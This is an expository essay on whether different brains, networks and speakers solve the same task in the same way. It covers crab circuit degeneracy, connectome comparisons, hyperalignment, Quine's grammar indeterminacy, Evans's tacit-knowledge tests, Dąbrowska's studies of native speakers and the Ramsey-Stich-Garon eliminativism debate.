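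In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated 20,250,000 (5⁶ × 6⁴) versions of this circuit. They combined five or six variants of each cell, which differed in the electrical currents that make it fire, with five or six strengths for each synapse. About 450,000 of the circuits, or 2%, produced a rhythm with timing in the range found in real lobsters. Some of these had almost indistinguishable rhythms although their cells and synapses had widely different settings. This is another example of degeneracy, like Yamaguti and Nakamura's rhythm-switching networks.

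Even in a degenerate system, most combinations of settings can fail, as 98% of these circuits did. The successful combinations are few but spread widely among the possible ones. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) found the same in a more abstract model. Even among circuits with closely similar timing, seven of the 15 settings varied over more than 94% of the range the model allowed.

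A single setting can vary this much because others compensate for it. *Using Multi-Compartment Ensemble Modeling As an Investigative Tool* cites an analysis by Hudson and Prinz in which the strengths of two currents in model cells were reliably correlated. Comparing one setting at a time would therefore exaggerate how freely circuits can differ. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* examined 31 settings of the pyloric circuit together. It found that the settings could change gradually from one combination to a very different one without losing the rhythm, but a small step in another direction could destroy it. Similar gradual paths connect the equivalent versions of Farrugia-Roberts's networks with spare units.

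Marder (2018), in an abstract for the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*, reports that in real animals, too, many of the properties that matter for the rhythm differ two- to sixfold between individuals. She suggests that each animal has found its own "good enough" solution. In crabs, the rhythm continues through large changes in temperature and acidity but breaks down under extreme ones, and the breakdowns expose hidden differences between animals. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls these differences "cryptic". Removing circles exposed the difference between the clock and pizza networks in much the same way.

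Biologists can find the LP neuron in every crab, so they can match the cell across animals even when the strengths of its connections differ. With separately trained networks, researchers usually don't know in advance which neurons correspond.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to people who speak the same language. A human brain has vastly more adjustable settings than a crab's stomach circuit, which leaves more room for different solutions. But speaking English requires far more than repeating three bursts in order, and each requirement rules out some solutions. The crab circuit shows that the same task can be done with different connection strengths, but we can't infer from it how widely those strengths vary among English speakers.

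### Wiring diagrams of worms and flies

In a few small animals, researchers have mapped nearly every connection in the brain and compared individuals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and each has a name because biologists can recognise it in every worm. In 2021 Witvliet and co-workers mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms of different ages. The overall layout stayed the same, but roughly four in ten of the connections between pairs of cells varied from worm to worm with no consistent relation to age. Most of these variable connections were weak, with few synapses, so strong connections varied much less between worms.

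Fruit flies show a similar pattern on a larger scale. In 2024 Schlegel and colleagues compared a complete map of one adult's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, with a map of a large part of another's. If two neurons shared more than ten synapses in one fly, the matching neurons were also connected in the other more than 90% of the time, while weaker connections were less likely to appear in both flies.

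These results suggest that brains of one species are neither wired at random nor copies of one another. But genes direct much of the wiring in both species, so the similarity between individuals is weak evidence about connections that depend on learning. The human cortex also has no list of named cells. Researchers cannot check whether a connection between two particular neurons in one speaker is present in another, because they do not know which neurons in the second speaker to examine. The fly study had a milder form of this problem because many fly neurons belong to types with several members, and researchers can match the types more confidently than the individual cells.

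A wiring diagram also shows only which cells connect and how many synapses they share. It omits the currents inside each cell, which were half of what varied in the simulations of the crustacean circuit. Two flies with identical diagrams could therefore still differ in how their neurons respond.

### Translating one person's activity into another's

If two people's patterns differ mainly in arrangement, researchers should be able to translate between them, as they do between networks. In 2011 James Haxby and co-workers introduced a method for this called hyperalignment. Volunteers watched the film *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in a scanner. At each moment, a person's response is a list of numbers, one for each voxel in the chosen region. If the table *A* holds one person's responses over time and *B* holds another's, the method looks for the rotation or reflection *R* that makes

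‖*A* − *BR*‖²

as small as possible, where the double bars measure the total size of the differences. After this step, each of the second person's new "voxels" is a blend of the old ones. By aligning one person after another in this way, Haxby and co-workers built a common space for the whole group.

A rotation of 1,000 voxels has 499,500 adjustable angles, so a good fit to the data used for fitting would prove little. Haxby and co-workers therefore fitted the rotations on one half of the film and tested them on the other. They tried to identify which 18-second stretch a person was watching by comparing that person's responses with other people's. They succeeded about 71% of the time with hyperalignment and about 32% of the time when the brains were matched only by anatomy. Chance would give less than 1%.

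Much of the voxel-level mismatch between people is thus a difference in arrangement. Hyperalignment uses rotations, which preserve distances, so it can work only to the extent that two people's representational geometries already agree. The Transmitter therefore describes measures based on such fits as partly geometric and partly predictive.

Haxby's study concerned a visual region, but a similar method works for language. In 2025 Bhattacharjee and co-workers used recordings from eight people with epilepsy who had electrodes on their brains and listened to the same 30-minute podcast. No two people had electrodes in the same places. The researchers looked for a small set of time-varying signals that all eight brains shared, and a separate rule for each person that turned those signals into activity at that person's electrodes. They used a language model's representations of the words to predict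 the activity. When they kept only the shared part of each electrode's signal, the average correlation between prediction and activity rose from 0.188 to 0.257, with the largest gains in language areas.

This is evidence that listeners share some responses that comparing electrodes by position would miss. The rise doesn't show that most of their activity is shared, because removing everything that was not common to the group also removed noise and personal responses, which made the remaining signal easier to predict.

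Some shared responses also appear in artificial networks. In 2025 Chen and Bonner compared many image-recognition networks with different designs and training goals. They measured how well each dimension of one network's activity could be predicted from the other networks, and from fMRI recordings of people who looked at the same pictures. The dimensions that recurred across networks also best matched the human brain. Keeping only a network's most widely shared dimensions, fewer than ten of them, barely reduced its similarity to the brain.

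Hosseini and co-workers (2024) selected some sentences that several language models represented similarly and others that the models represented differently. The models predicted people's brain responses better for the first group. Whatever leads the models to similar representations evidently has some counterpart in the brain. But a scanner picks up only coarse differences between sentences, and coarse distinctions may be the easiest for any two systems to share.

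These methods all depend on giving people the same material and keeping the responses they share. A response that only one listener has drops out of the common space or counts as noise, even if it is stable and affects how that person understands the sentence. Researchers can also miss a difference because of the material they choose. For example, if two speakers disagree about whether an unusual sentence is grammatical, researchers can't detect this with a podcast that has no such sentence.

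## Whether speakers of English share a grammar

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, compared speakers of the same language to different bushes trimmed into identical elephants. His example is two men who both use the word "red" correctly, although one is red-green colour-blind. Other people rewarded both men for using the word correctly and discouraged their mistakes. The man with normal sight learned to respond to the effect of red light on his eyes. The colour-blind man learned to combine clues such as brightness, shape and setting, so he also calls sunsets and boiled lobsters red, but not grass or live lobsters. People can correct only what they can observe, so speakers come to agree in what they say and when, whatever happens inside them.

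This example concerns the link between a word and experience. Two speakers could recognise red things differently and still combine words by the same rules. They could also follow the same rules using different brain connections, just as networks with different weights can check a list by the same method. Quine needed a separate argument about grammar, which he gave ten years later.

### Two grammars for the same sentences

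Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two schools in Denmark. One teaches boys English from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, and the other uses a more streamlined grammar. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, and all the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned it, in Quine's sense that they know its rules and can state them. Both also fit the speech of native speakers who have studied neither, just as the law of falling bodies fits the motion of a falling stone.

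A much smaller example uses the names Ann, Tom and Sue, the verbs "saw" and "heard", and the word "slept". Here are two grammars for it:

- **Predicate grammar:** A sentence is a name followed by a predicate. A predicate is either "slept" or a verb followed by a name.
- **Opener grammar:** A sentence is either an opener followed by a name, or a name followed by "slept". An opener is a name followed by a verb.

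Both grammars allow the same 21 sentences, three with "slept" and 18 like "Ann saw Tom". If we also let speakers join any two sentences with "and", both allow the same infinite set. But the predicate grammar divides "Ann saw Tom" into "Ann" and "saw Tom", while the opener grammar divides it into "Ann saw" and "Tom".

Linguists usually prefer the first division. Quine asks what would make it the one that speakers unconsciously follow. Asking speakers whether "saw Tom" is a real part of the sentence doesn't help, because we don't know what the question means until we have a test for real parts. Saying that the simplest grammar must be the right one doesn't help either. If only one grammar were simple enough to be plausible, linguists could choose it for its simplicity, without attributing any unconscious preference to speakers. The claim that speakers prefer one grammar matters only if several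 are about equally manageable.

Quine accepts that speakers build sentences from parts, since nobody could learn an infinite number of sentences one by one. He objects that nobody has explained how unconsciously following one set of rules differs from unconsciously following an equivalent set. He wants the difference to show in behaviour, and suggests it might show in the transformations or inferences speakers accept.

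English offers some evidence of this kind. In "Ann saw Tom, and Sue did too", the word "did" stands for "saw Tom", which is a single part only in the predicate grammar. But people can also say "Ann saw, and Sue heard, Tom", which joins two openers. Someone who prefers the opener grammar can also add rules to cover each new kind of sentence it has to allow. Such evidence can make one grammar clumsier than the other, but it can't by itself show which one a speaker uses.

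### A set of sentences or a way of producing them

In 1975 the philosopher David Lewis treated a language as a set of pairs, each made up of a string of sounds or marks and its meaning. A population uses a language if its members keep up conventions of truthfulness and trust because they want to communicate. Different grammars can produce the same pairs, and the conventions don't determine which one the population uses. Lewis therefore knew of "no promising way to make objective sense" of the claim that a population uses one grammar rather than an equivalent one. He also thought that a population could use a language even if nobody in it had an internal grammar.

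According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noam Chomsky holds that a person has a language if it is represented in their language faculty, a component of the brain. On this view, a linguist's grammar is a theory of what that person's brain represents, so it can be wrong even if it allows all the right sentences.

*‘I’ before ‘E’* (2012), a blog essay, defends Chomsky's view with an example from arithmetic. The rules |*x* − 1| and √(*x*² − 2*x* + 1) give the same answer for every number, but it still makes sense to ask which one a machine uses. Its errors can show which. Suppose a calculator keeps only eight digits and *x* is 1.00001. The first rule gives 0.00001, but the second gives 0 because the calculator rounds *x*² to 1.0000200 and the remaining digits cancel. Two procedures for the same function can therefore behave differently on a machine with limits, and human speakers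 have limits too.

The essay also argues that a set of pairs leaves too much unexplained. Speakers can use "Was the guest who fed waffles fed the parking meter?" only to ask whether someone fed the guest a parking meter, which is absurd. They can't use it to ask the more sensible question of whether the guest who was fed waffles fed the parking meter. Lewis can define English as a set that excludes the sensible meaning, but that doesn't explain why children learn a language with this restriction. An explanation has to mention how they build and interpret sentences. This is good reason to think each speaker has some procedure for doing so, but speakers with different procedures could still obey the same restriction.

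Lewis and Chomsky disagree less than it seems, because Lewis's doubt is about populations and Chomsky's claim is about individuals. If half of English speakers used the predicate grammar and half used the opener grammar, each speaker would have a definite grammar but the population would not share one, as with Quine's Danish schoolboys.

Chomsky is most interested in properties of the brain that all humans share. An inborn language faculty could lead children towards similar grammars, much as weight decay narrowed the range of attention heads that training produced. But a child learning English might still be able to acquire any of several grammars.

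Communication could also push speakers towards the same inner mechanism. Darmstadter (1974), in *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, considers two people who agree with the same sentence while their brains are in different states. People predict what others will do partly by imagining what they would do if they agreed with the same sentences, so speakers with different mechanisms would make some wrong predictions. Darmstadter expects them to adopt a common mechanism gradually, although he admits that his arguments don't establish this. His argument about belief doesn't carry over well to grammar, because "Ann saw Tom" has the same meaning under both grammars above, and a listener who groups the words differently from the speaker need not make any wrong predictions.

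### Which sentences change together

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1981 that we could find out how a speaker's knowledge is organised by seeing which sentences they learn or lose together. Wright's *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986) describes Evans's example, a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If the name *a* refers to John and the predicate *F* applies to bald things, *Fa* means that John is bald.

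One theory of this language is a list of 100 sentences with their meanings. Another has 21 rules: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining a name with a predicate. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories.

For Evans, a speaker tacitly knows that *a* refers to John if the speaker has an inner state that, together with the state for any predicate, causes the speaker to judge that a sentence combining *a* with that predicate is true exactly when the predicate applies to John. A speaker who fits the word-by-word theory has 20 such states. The speaker's understanding of each sentence depends on two of them, and each state contributes to the understanding of ten sentences. A speaker who fits the list has 100 states, one for each sentence.

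The two kinds of speaker should learn and forget differently. Suppose someone has heard *a* with every predicate and *F* with every name, which makes 19 sentences. A speaker with a state for each word could then understand the other 81, but a speaker with only a list could not. If the speaker with a state for each word lost the state for *a*, they would lose the ten sentences that contain it, and losing the state for *F* as well would bring the total to 19. The speaker with a list could lose any single sentence and keep the rest.

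A third theory has no separate rule for combining words and builds the combination into the rule for each predicate. For example, *F* followed by a name is true if the thing named is bald. This theory has 20 rules instead of 21 and predicts the same patterns when a speaker learns or loses a word. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), another blog essay, describes the philosopher Martin Davies's 1987 proposal to tell these two theories apart by how speakers revise what they know. Suppose people start using *Fa* to mean that John was bald, and shift all the other sentences to the past tense in the same way. A speaker with one rule for combining words could change all 100 sentences by revising that rule. A speaker with a separate rule for each predicate would have to revise ten rules, and could instead change only the ten sentences with *F*.

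We can apply the same test to the two small grammars of English. Forgetting the word "Tom" doesn't distinguish them, because either way the speaker loses the same 11 sentences. But revising a rule does. The table gives the effect of reversing the order in one rule at a time, when Ann is still the one who sees or sleeps:

| Rule reversed | "Ann saw Tom" becomes | "Ann slept" becomes |
|---|---|---|
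| Predicate grammar: name + predicate | saw Tom Ann | slept Ann |
| Predicate grammar: verb + name | Ann Tom saw | Ann slept |
| Opener grammar: opener + name | Tom Ann saw | Ann slept |
| Opener grammar: name + verb | saw Ann Tom | Ann slept |
| Opener grammar: name + "slept" | Ann saw Tom | slept Ann |

No two rows are the same, so the grammars change in different ways even though they allow the same sentences. Researchers could teach people a made-up dialect in which "Ann slept" becomes "slept Ann", then ask them how to say "Ann saw Tom". If they answered "saw Tom Ann", that would suggest one rule covers both sentences, as in the predicate grammar. If they kept the ordinary order, that would favour the opener grammar, but less strongly, because they might have learned an exception for "slept". Adults might also solve the task by conscious reasoning that they don't use in ordinary speech.

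Slips of the tongue could provide evidence without any teaching. If speakers often moved "saw Tom" as a block but never moved "Ann saw", they would probably be assembling sentences from predicates. Brain damage might also provide evidence, because losing the rule that joins a name to a predicate would remove both "Ann slept" and "Ann saw Tom" in the predicate grammar, while no single loss in the opener grammar would remove both. Each of these tests concerns one speaker, so to find out whether speakers share a grammar, researchers would have to repeat them with many people and see whether the same sentences changed together.

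### Why patterns of loss can mislead

Davies invented a case to show that a speaker can lose all the sentences containing a word at once, even without separate knowledge of that word. The speaker works out the meanings of Evans's 100 sentences from a list and stores them in a ten-by-ten grid, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. The cells need two nutrients, one delivered along rows and the other along columns. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker loses the ten sentences that share a name. This looks like the loss of a word, but the grid contains only whole sentences. Strokes raise a similar difficulty in real patients, because a stroke can damage everything that depends on one blood vessel, whether or not a rule connects what is lost.

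Revision should show whether a speaker uses the grid, since correcting the entry for one sentence would leave the rest of its row unchanged. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* questions whether this is enough, because someone might invent a similar explanation for revision. That explanation would need a mechanism that updates a whole row whenever one entry changes, and a speaker with such a mechanism would start to resemble one who stores each word once. The possibility of such explanations therefore makes the test less certain but not useless.

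Wright objects that the evidence doesn't require rules about the meanings of words. A theorist could keep the list of 100 sentences and add that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence with *a*. This would account for the same patterns of learning and loss. The objection is a problem for the claim that the state represents the fact that *a* refers to John. It matters less for comparing speakers, because we can still ask whether two people have the same states connecting the same sentences.

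Evans did not regard these states as ordinary beliefs either. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous can use that belief in many ways, such as keeping the food from children or taking small doses to build up resistance. A speaker uses the rule for *a* only to speak and understand sentences that contain *a*. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that such a state isn't knowledge of any kind. Even if that is right, two speakers could have the same set of states or different ones.

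### Native speakers who understand sentences differently

Quine's puzzle rests on the assumption, which he knew was a simplification, that speakers agree about which sentences belong to their language. Linguists count "This stone is thinking about Vienna" as grammatical, although ordinary speakers might reject it as bizarre. A linguist collects sentences that speakers use or accept, then looks for simple rules that cover them, tidying up some of the data in the process. Some of the apparent agreement between speakers could therefore come from the tidying.

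The linguist Ewa Dąbrowska has tested whether native speakers understand the same constructions. Dąbrowska and Street (2006), in *Individual differences in language attainment*, compared native and non-native speakers of English, each divided into a more educated and a less educated group. The participants had to identify who performed the action in active and passive sentences. Some sentences described likely events, such as a dog biting a man, and others described unlikely ones, such as a man biting a dog. The more educated native speakers and both groups of non-native speakers made almost no mistakes. The less educated native speakers did well only on the likely events:

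| Type of sentence | Example | Less educated native speakers | Answer if one goes by what is likely | Answer if one picks the first noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, active | The dog bit the man | Near 100% | Right | Right |
| Likely, passive | The man was bitten by the dog | Near 100% | Right | Wrong |
| Unlikely, active | The man bit the dog | 65% | Wrong | Right |
| Unlikely, passive | The dog was bitten by the man | 36% | Wrong | Wrong |

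Someone who guessed between the two nouns would be right about half the time, so 36% suggests that something led these speakers towards the wrong answer. Choosing the first noun every time can't explain this, because it would have produced mistakes on the likely passives. Relying only on what is likely can't fully explain it either, because every answer about an unlikely event would then have been wrong. Some people could have followed the grammar while others went by what usually happens, or individuals could have been inconsistent. The group scores don't distinguish these possibilities.

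The score for unlikely active sentences supports the objection that the test measured attention as well as grammar. Native speakers almost certainly know how to interpret "The man bit the dog", yet these speakers got about a third of such sentences wrong, perhaps because they read quickly or assumed that the sentence contained a mistake. So only the further drop of 29 percentage points from active to passive could reflect weaker knowledge of the passive, and some of that drop could come from the extra effort that passives require.

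Schooling could also affect the scores without changing anyone's grammar. Lessons give people practice in treating a sentence as a puzzle and ignoring whether it makes sense. Dąbrowska and Street suggest that understanding unlikely passives depends partly on the ability to reflect on language, which lessons in a foreign language may strengthen. This would explain why the less educated non-native speakers did so well. They had probably met fewer passives than the native speakers had, so the number of passives a person has met is unlikely to be the only cause.

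Street and Dąbrowska (2010), in *More individual differences in language attainment*, asked people to choose the picture that matched a sentence. They tested passives and sentences with "every", such as "Every dog is in a basket" and "Every basket has a dog in it". If a picture shows three dogs in baskets and one empty basket, the first sentence is true and the second is false. People with more education understood almost all the sentences, while those with less education did as well only on simple active ones.

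They then trained some of the low scorers on passives and others on sentences with "every". Each group improved greatly on the construction it had practised, but not on the other. If the low scores had come only from carelessness or unfamiliarity with tests, practice with one construction should have helped with both. This is the best evidence that part of the difference between speakers is in how well they know particular constructions. It also suggests that the difference is not deep, because brief training removed much of it.

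The differences extend beyond passives and sentences with "every". *This is the native speaker that the non-native speaker outperformed* (Street, 2017) found that education also considerably affected how native speakers understood sentences like its title. *Language Analytic Ability, Print Exposure, Memory and Comprehension of Complex Syntax* (Winckel and Dąbrowska, 2024) studied other possible influences, including skill at analysing language, the amount people read, and memory. Separating these influences matters because a speaker with a poor memory could have the same rules as everyone else and still lose track of a long sentence.

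Ordinary conversation would seldom reveal such differences. A listener who interprets passives by guessing what is likely, such as that a dog bit a man rather than the reverse, will usually be right, so nobody will have a reason to correct the method. Correction makes speakers alike only where it happens, as trimming does with Quine's bushes. Two speakers can therefore agree on familiar sentences and disagree on odd ones, just as networks with equal test scores can compute different functions.

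Speakers may also differ in how general their rule for the passive is. In *Lexically specific knowledge and individual differences in adult native speakers’ processing*, Street and Dąbrowska measured how quickly and accurately people understood active and passive sentences with different verbs. They found evidence that people store some knowledge of the passive verb by verb. This resembles Evans's choice between a list and a set of rules, except that one speaker could have both. To find out how much a person relies on each, researchers could adapt Evans's test by training low scorers on passives with one group of verbs and then testing them with another. If they also improved on the new verbs, the training would have strengthened a general rule. Otherwise, they would have learned only about the verbs they had practised.

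## The argument that shared knowledge has no common inner basis

One English speaker may understand passive sentences by applying a general rule and another by relying on what they know about each verb, yet we say both know what "The man was bitten by the dog" means. We ordinarily group people by what they know or believe, whatever their brains are like. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works like certain neural networks, people who share a belief may share no internal feature that makes it the same belief. They concluded that, in that case, beliefs as we ordinarily understand them do not exist.

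### Networks A and B

Their main example is Network A, which has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. (This is not the exclusive-or network labelled A earlier.) It classifies sentences such as "Dogs have fur" as true or false. The first eight inputs encode the animal ("Dogs" is 11000011) and the other eight encode the property ("fur" is 00001111). Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither sentence was in its training set.

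They then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra sentence. In both networks, many connections contribute to every answer, and each connection affects the answers to many sentences. Semantic networks, an older type of memory model, instead store each fact as a separate node with links to the concepts it involves, so a researcher can add "Fish have eggs" without changing anything else.

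Ramsey and colleagues don't compare A with a second network trained on the same 16 sentences. A new seed alone would have changed the weights, so we can't tell how many of the differences between A and B come from the added sentence. Some may be only differences of arrangement. If the hidden units use the common S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, reordering units and flipping signs (with an adjustment to the output's constant) gives each network at least 4! × 2⁴ = 384 equivalent sets of weights.

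The 16 sentences are also less independent than they look. The codes for fur, paws, legs and fleas each contain at least four 1s, while those for scales, fins and gills each contain two. All 16 answers fit one pattern:

| Animal | Property code with four or more 1s | Property code with two 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs or cats | True | False |
| Fish | False | True |

This is exclusive-or again. A sentence is true when either the animal is a fish or the property's code has at least four 1s, but not both. The two sentences that Network A judged without being trained on them fit this rule, and so does "Fish have eggs", because the code for "eggs" has only three 1s. Two hidden units are enough to apply the rule, and they can use the method of either the sum network or the difference network described earlier. Networks trained on these sentences could therefore differ in method as well as in weights.

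Network A may therefore have learned one rule instead of 16 facts. If so, we shouldn't expect any part of it to stand for "Dogs have fur" alone. Nobody can work out from a rule like this that the car keys are in the refrigerator, so the example is a poor guide to how a network would store unrelated facts. Ramsey and colleagues accept that their networks are toys but think larger ones could have the same properties.

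### From the networks to beliefs

The argument has four premises:

1. In ordinary talk, a belief is a separate inner state with its own content, and it can cause actions and other beliefs.
2. In networks like A and B, no separate state stores a single proposition, and the networks that store a given proposition have no feature in common that the theory of such networks can describe.
3. If the best theory of human memory describes networks of this kind, it therefore contains nothing that we could plausibly identify with a belief.
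4. If a better theory contains nothing that we could identify with the things an older theory described, those things do not exist.

To support the first premise, Ramsey and colleagues point out that we can say Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys were in the refrigerator. We also assume that a person can use one belief and not another in reaching a conclusion. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have used his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both, and we expect there to be a fact about which he used. Ramsey and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition produced an output in Network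 A, because the same weights store all of them.

The second premise also concerns what different believers share. Psychologists treat "remembers that dogs have fur" as a property that supports predictions about new cases, as "is made of copper" does. But one could train indefinitely many networks to store this fact along with various others. Ramsey and colleagues hold that these networks would share no such property that could be described in connectionist theory, the theory of neural networks as models of the mind. They call the networks "a chaotically disjunctive set" because a theorist could only list them as this network, or that one, or the next.

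The last premise needs care, because replacing a theory doesn't always mean that the things it described don't exist. Copernicus corrected Ptolemy's account of the planets, but the planets were still real. But phlogiston, a substance chemists once used to explain burning, turned out not to exist. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart and admit that it is a judgement call. They group beliefs with phlogiston because weights and activations seem so unlike beliefs.

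They argue that if human memory works like Network A, people have no beliefs, but they take no position on whether it does. They note that anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can use the same argument against such models of memory. The argument also requires that the models describe thinking itself. If a network were only the machinery on which a semantic network runs, the separate states would exist in the semantic network and the argument would not apply.

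Memory may not work this way. Henry will remember where the keys are if we tell him once, whereas Network A would need retraining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the objection that networks whose signals travel only forwards are too weak to explain even short-term memory. These points count against the networks as models of people but do not refute the conditional thesis.

### What ordinary talk of belief requires

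Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that we ordinarily treat beliefs as distinct inner causes but denies that each belief must therefore have its own separate part in the machinery. Something spread over many connections can still have effects, and Egan objects that Ramsey and colleagues never argue for the step from "no separate part stores this proposition" to "the stored proposition plays no causal role".

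She compares a belief to the gene for sickle cell disease. Geneticists treat the gene as one cause with a distinct effect, even if biochemistry has no separate category for its complicated structure. The comparison shows that a cause can be a single item in one science without being a single item in the science below it. It is imperfect, though, because the gene occupies one place on a chromosome, whereas "Dogs have fur" has no place of its own in Network A.

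Egan also cites evidence that by the age of six or seven, children can explain people's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. Nothing suggests that they have any view about how the brain stores beliefs. On her account, ordinary talk about beliefs and desires could still turn out to be wrong, for example if most apparent people were robots that Martians controlled remotely. Discovering that memories overlap in the brain would not be enough to show that such talk is wrong.

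The philosopher Andy Clark's account of belief requires even less of the brain. In *Dealing in Futures*, he points out that we use sentences to describe cooking and geology without supposing that either contains anything like a sentence. He thinks that when we say someone believes something, we are describing what the whole person can do. Knowing that an object is a mine and not a rock might depend on many networks, each handling a fragment of the task that has no everyday name. It would still be legitimate and true to say that the person knows this, even though no single part of the brain stored the belief.

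Stich (1994) explains in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* that Clark doesn't want to credit beliefs to a machine that could behave like a person by looking up every response in an enormous table. Clark therefore adds two requirements for having beliefs. A believer must be able to recognise its own past mistakes in applying a concept, and must sometimes have conscious experiences involving the concept. Stich replies that his cat probably fails the first requirement, though his family has no doubt that the cat has beliefs.

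His more serious complaint is that philosophers on all sides, including him, had been stating what ordinary people think without asking them. Egan's evidence about children only partly answers this. It shows that people can talk about beliefs without a theory of the brain, but not what they would say if they learned that nothing in the brain corresponded to any single belief. Even so, it supports Egan's modest reading better than Ramsey and colleagues' examples support theirs, because those examples show that we distinguish between beliefs, which Egan can accept.

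### Whether one stored fact can act without another

Clark also proposed a way to identify which belief caused an action without finding a separate inner part for each belief. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich (1991) gives the example of someone who sees a car crash and calls the emergency services. The person wouldn't have called without believing there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur, so of these two beliefs only the one about the crash was a cause.

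Stich objects that Clark's test fails when either of two beliefs could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion from the belief about the train, but without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and concluded the same thing. The test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. This is a good objection to the test, but the same problem arises with any backup cause. If one stone breaks a window just before another would have, the window would have broken without the first stone too. So the failure of Clark's test doesn't show that networks lack separate causes.

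Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, attacked the inference. They read Ramsey and colleagues as assuming that when the units and connections that store one item are active, every other item stored in them is active too, and they built a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single item even though its storage is spread out.

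An even smaller network shows how this is possible. It has two input units, one output unit and two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂. Question P is the input (1, 1), so its answer is *w*₁ + *w*₂. Question Q is the input (1, −1), so its answer is *w*₁ − *w*₂. A positive answer means "yes", and zero means that the network has nothing stored:

| Facts stored | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Answer to P | Answer to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
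| P and Q | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| P only | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Q only | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Forgetting Q changes both weights but not the answer to P. When someone asks P, both connections are active, but the stored fact Q contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to the answer.

Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel that the features of their model that act separately are not truly spread out, while the features that are spread out do not act separately. One could say the same here, since the sum of the two weights stores P alone and their difference stores Q alone. But this reply makes the argument depend on how one describes the network. The same storage looks spread out when described by single weights and separate when described by sums and differences, much as a rotation can turn a blend of many units into a single direction. Ramsey and colleagues had conceded that discovering a hidden system of separate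 storage would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought critics had to show that such a system was likely, not merely possible.

The two facts separate perfectly because their input patterns are at right angles and the network only multiplies and adds. Perfect separation isn't guaranteed in Network A, because its codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share six of their eight 1s and its hidden units do more than multiply and add. According to PhilArchive, Daniel Haybron argued in 2000 that any difficulty in explaining a network's behaviour by particular stored facts comes from storing several facts in the same connections, not from spreading each fact over many. A fact spread over a thousand connections could still act alone if those connections stored nothing else.

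Ramsey and colleagues object to identifying separate beliefs with activations instead of weights. A network has only one pattern of activation at a time, such as the values Network A's four hidden units take when it receives "Dogs have fur", whereas you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. A belief could instead be the network's lasting disposition to produce a particular pattern when it receives the sentence. They accept that such dispositions last, but see no way to say that one of them acted on a given occasion while another did not. The two-weight network shows that this distinction can make sense in a simple case. Whether it does in a large network depends on how that network stores its facts.

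### Whether the networks have a common feature

Nobody has found a pattern of weights that all networks storing a given fact must share. The claim that they share no feature at all is much stronger, because connectionist theory also describes activation patterns, the distances between them and the effects of changing them. Laakso and Cottrell found similar distances in networks of different sizes, and later researchers found some features that recur across training runs. These similarities are described only in terms of activations, so they fall within the connectionist language in which Ramsey and colleagues said no common property could be found. Ramsey later revised this claim, moving closer to Forster and Saidel's criticism of it.

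But these measurements don't yet identify a common basis for one belief, since two networks could have nearly the same distances even if one got a fact wrong. A better test would be to train many networks on the same sentences, but mark "Dogs have fur" true for half the networks and false for the other half. If one inner measurement separated the two groups, and also worked on new networks, the networks storing that fact would have something inside in common. The measurement couldn't just be the output for "Dogs have fur", because that would separate the groups without showing how they store the fact.

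A higher-level description can also reflect the data more than the network. In the early 1990s, Jeffrey Elman trained networks to predict the next word in a text and found that their hidden patterns fell into groups such as nouns and verbs. *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation* (Thornton, 1994) reconsidered such findings in light of Finch and Chater's work on linguistic categories. If simple statistics of a text produce the same groups, finding them in a network is weak evidence about how the network works. The groups could still be a real feature that several networks share, but they may not be what produces the networks' answers.

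The measurements therefore bear on the second premise's claim that the networks have nothing in common. They can't settle what ordinary people mean by "belief", and distances can't show whether one stored fact had an effect while another did not. Experiments that change activations do test causes, but the attention-head swaps described earlier tracked information in the prompt, such as who received the drink. To test for separate stored facts, researchers would have to remove one fact from a network, then check that it kept the others and still drew the same conclusions from them.

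### Whether beliefs would then not exist

Stich came to doubt the last premise within a year or so of the original paper. If everyday psychology makes many false claims about beliefs, whether beliefs exist depends on how the word "belief" refers. If it refers only to things that fit most of what we say about beliefs, there may be none. The philosopher William Lycan holds instead that the word refers to some real kind of inner state, which we could be badly wrong about.

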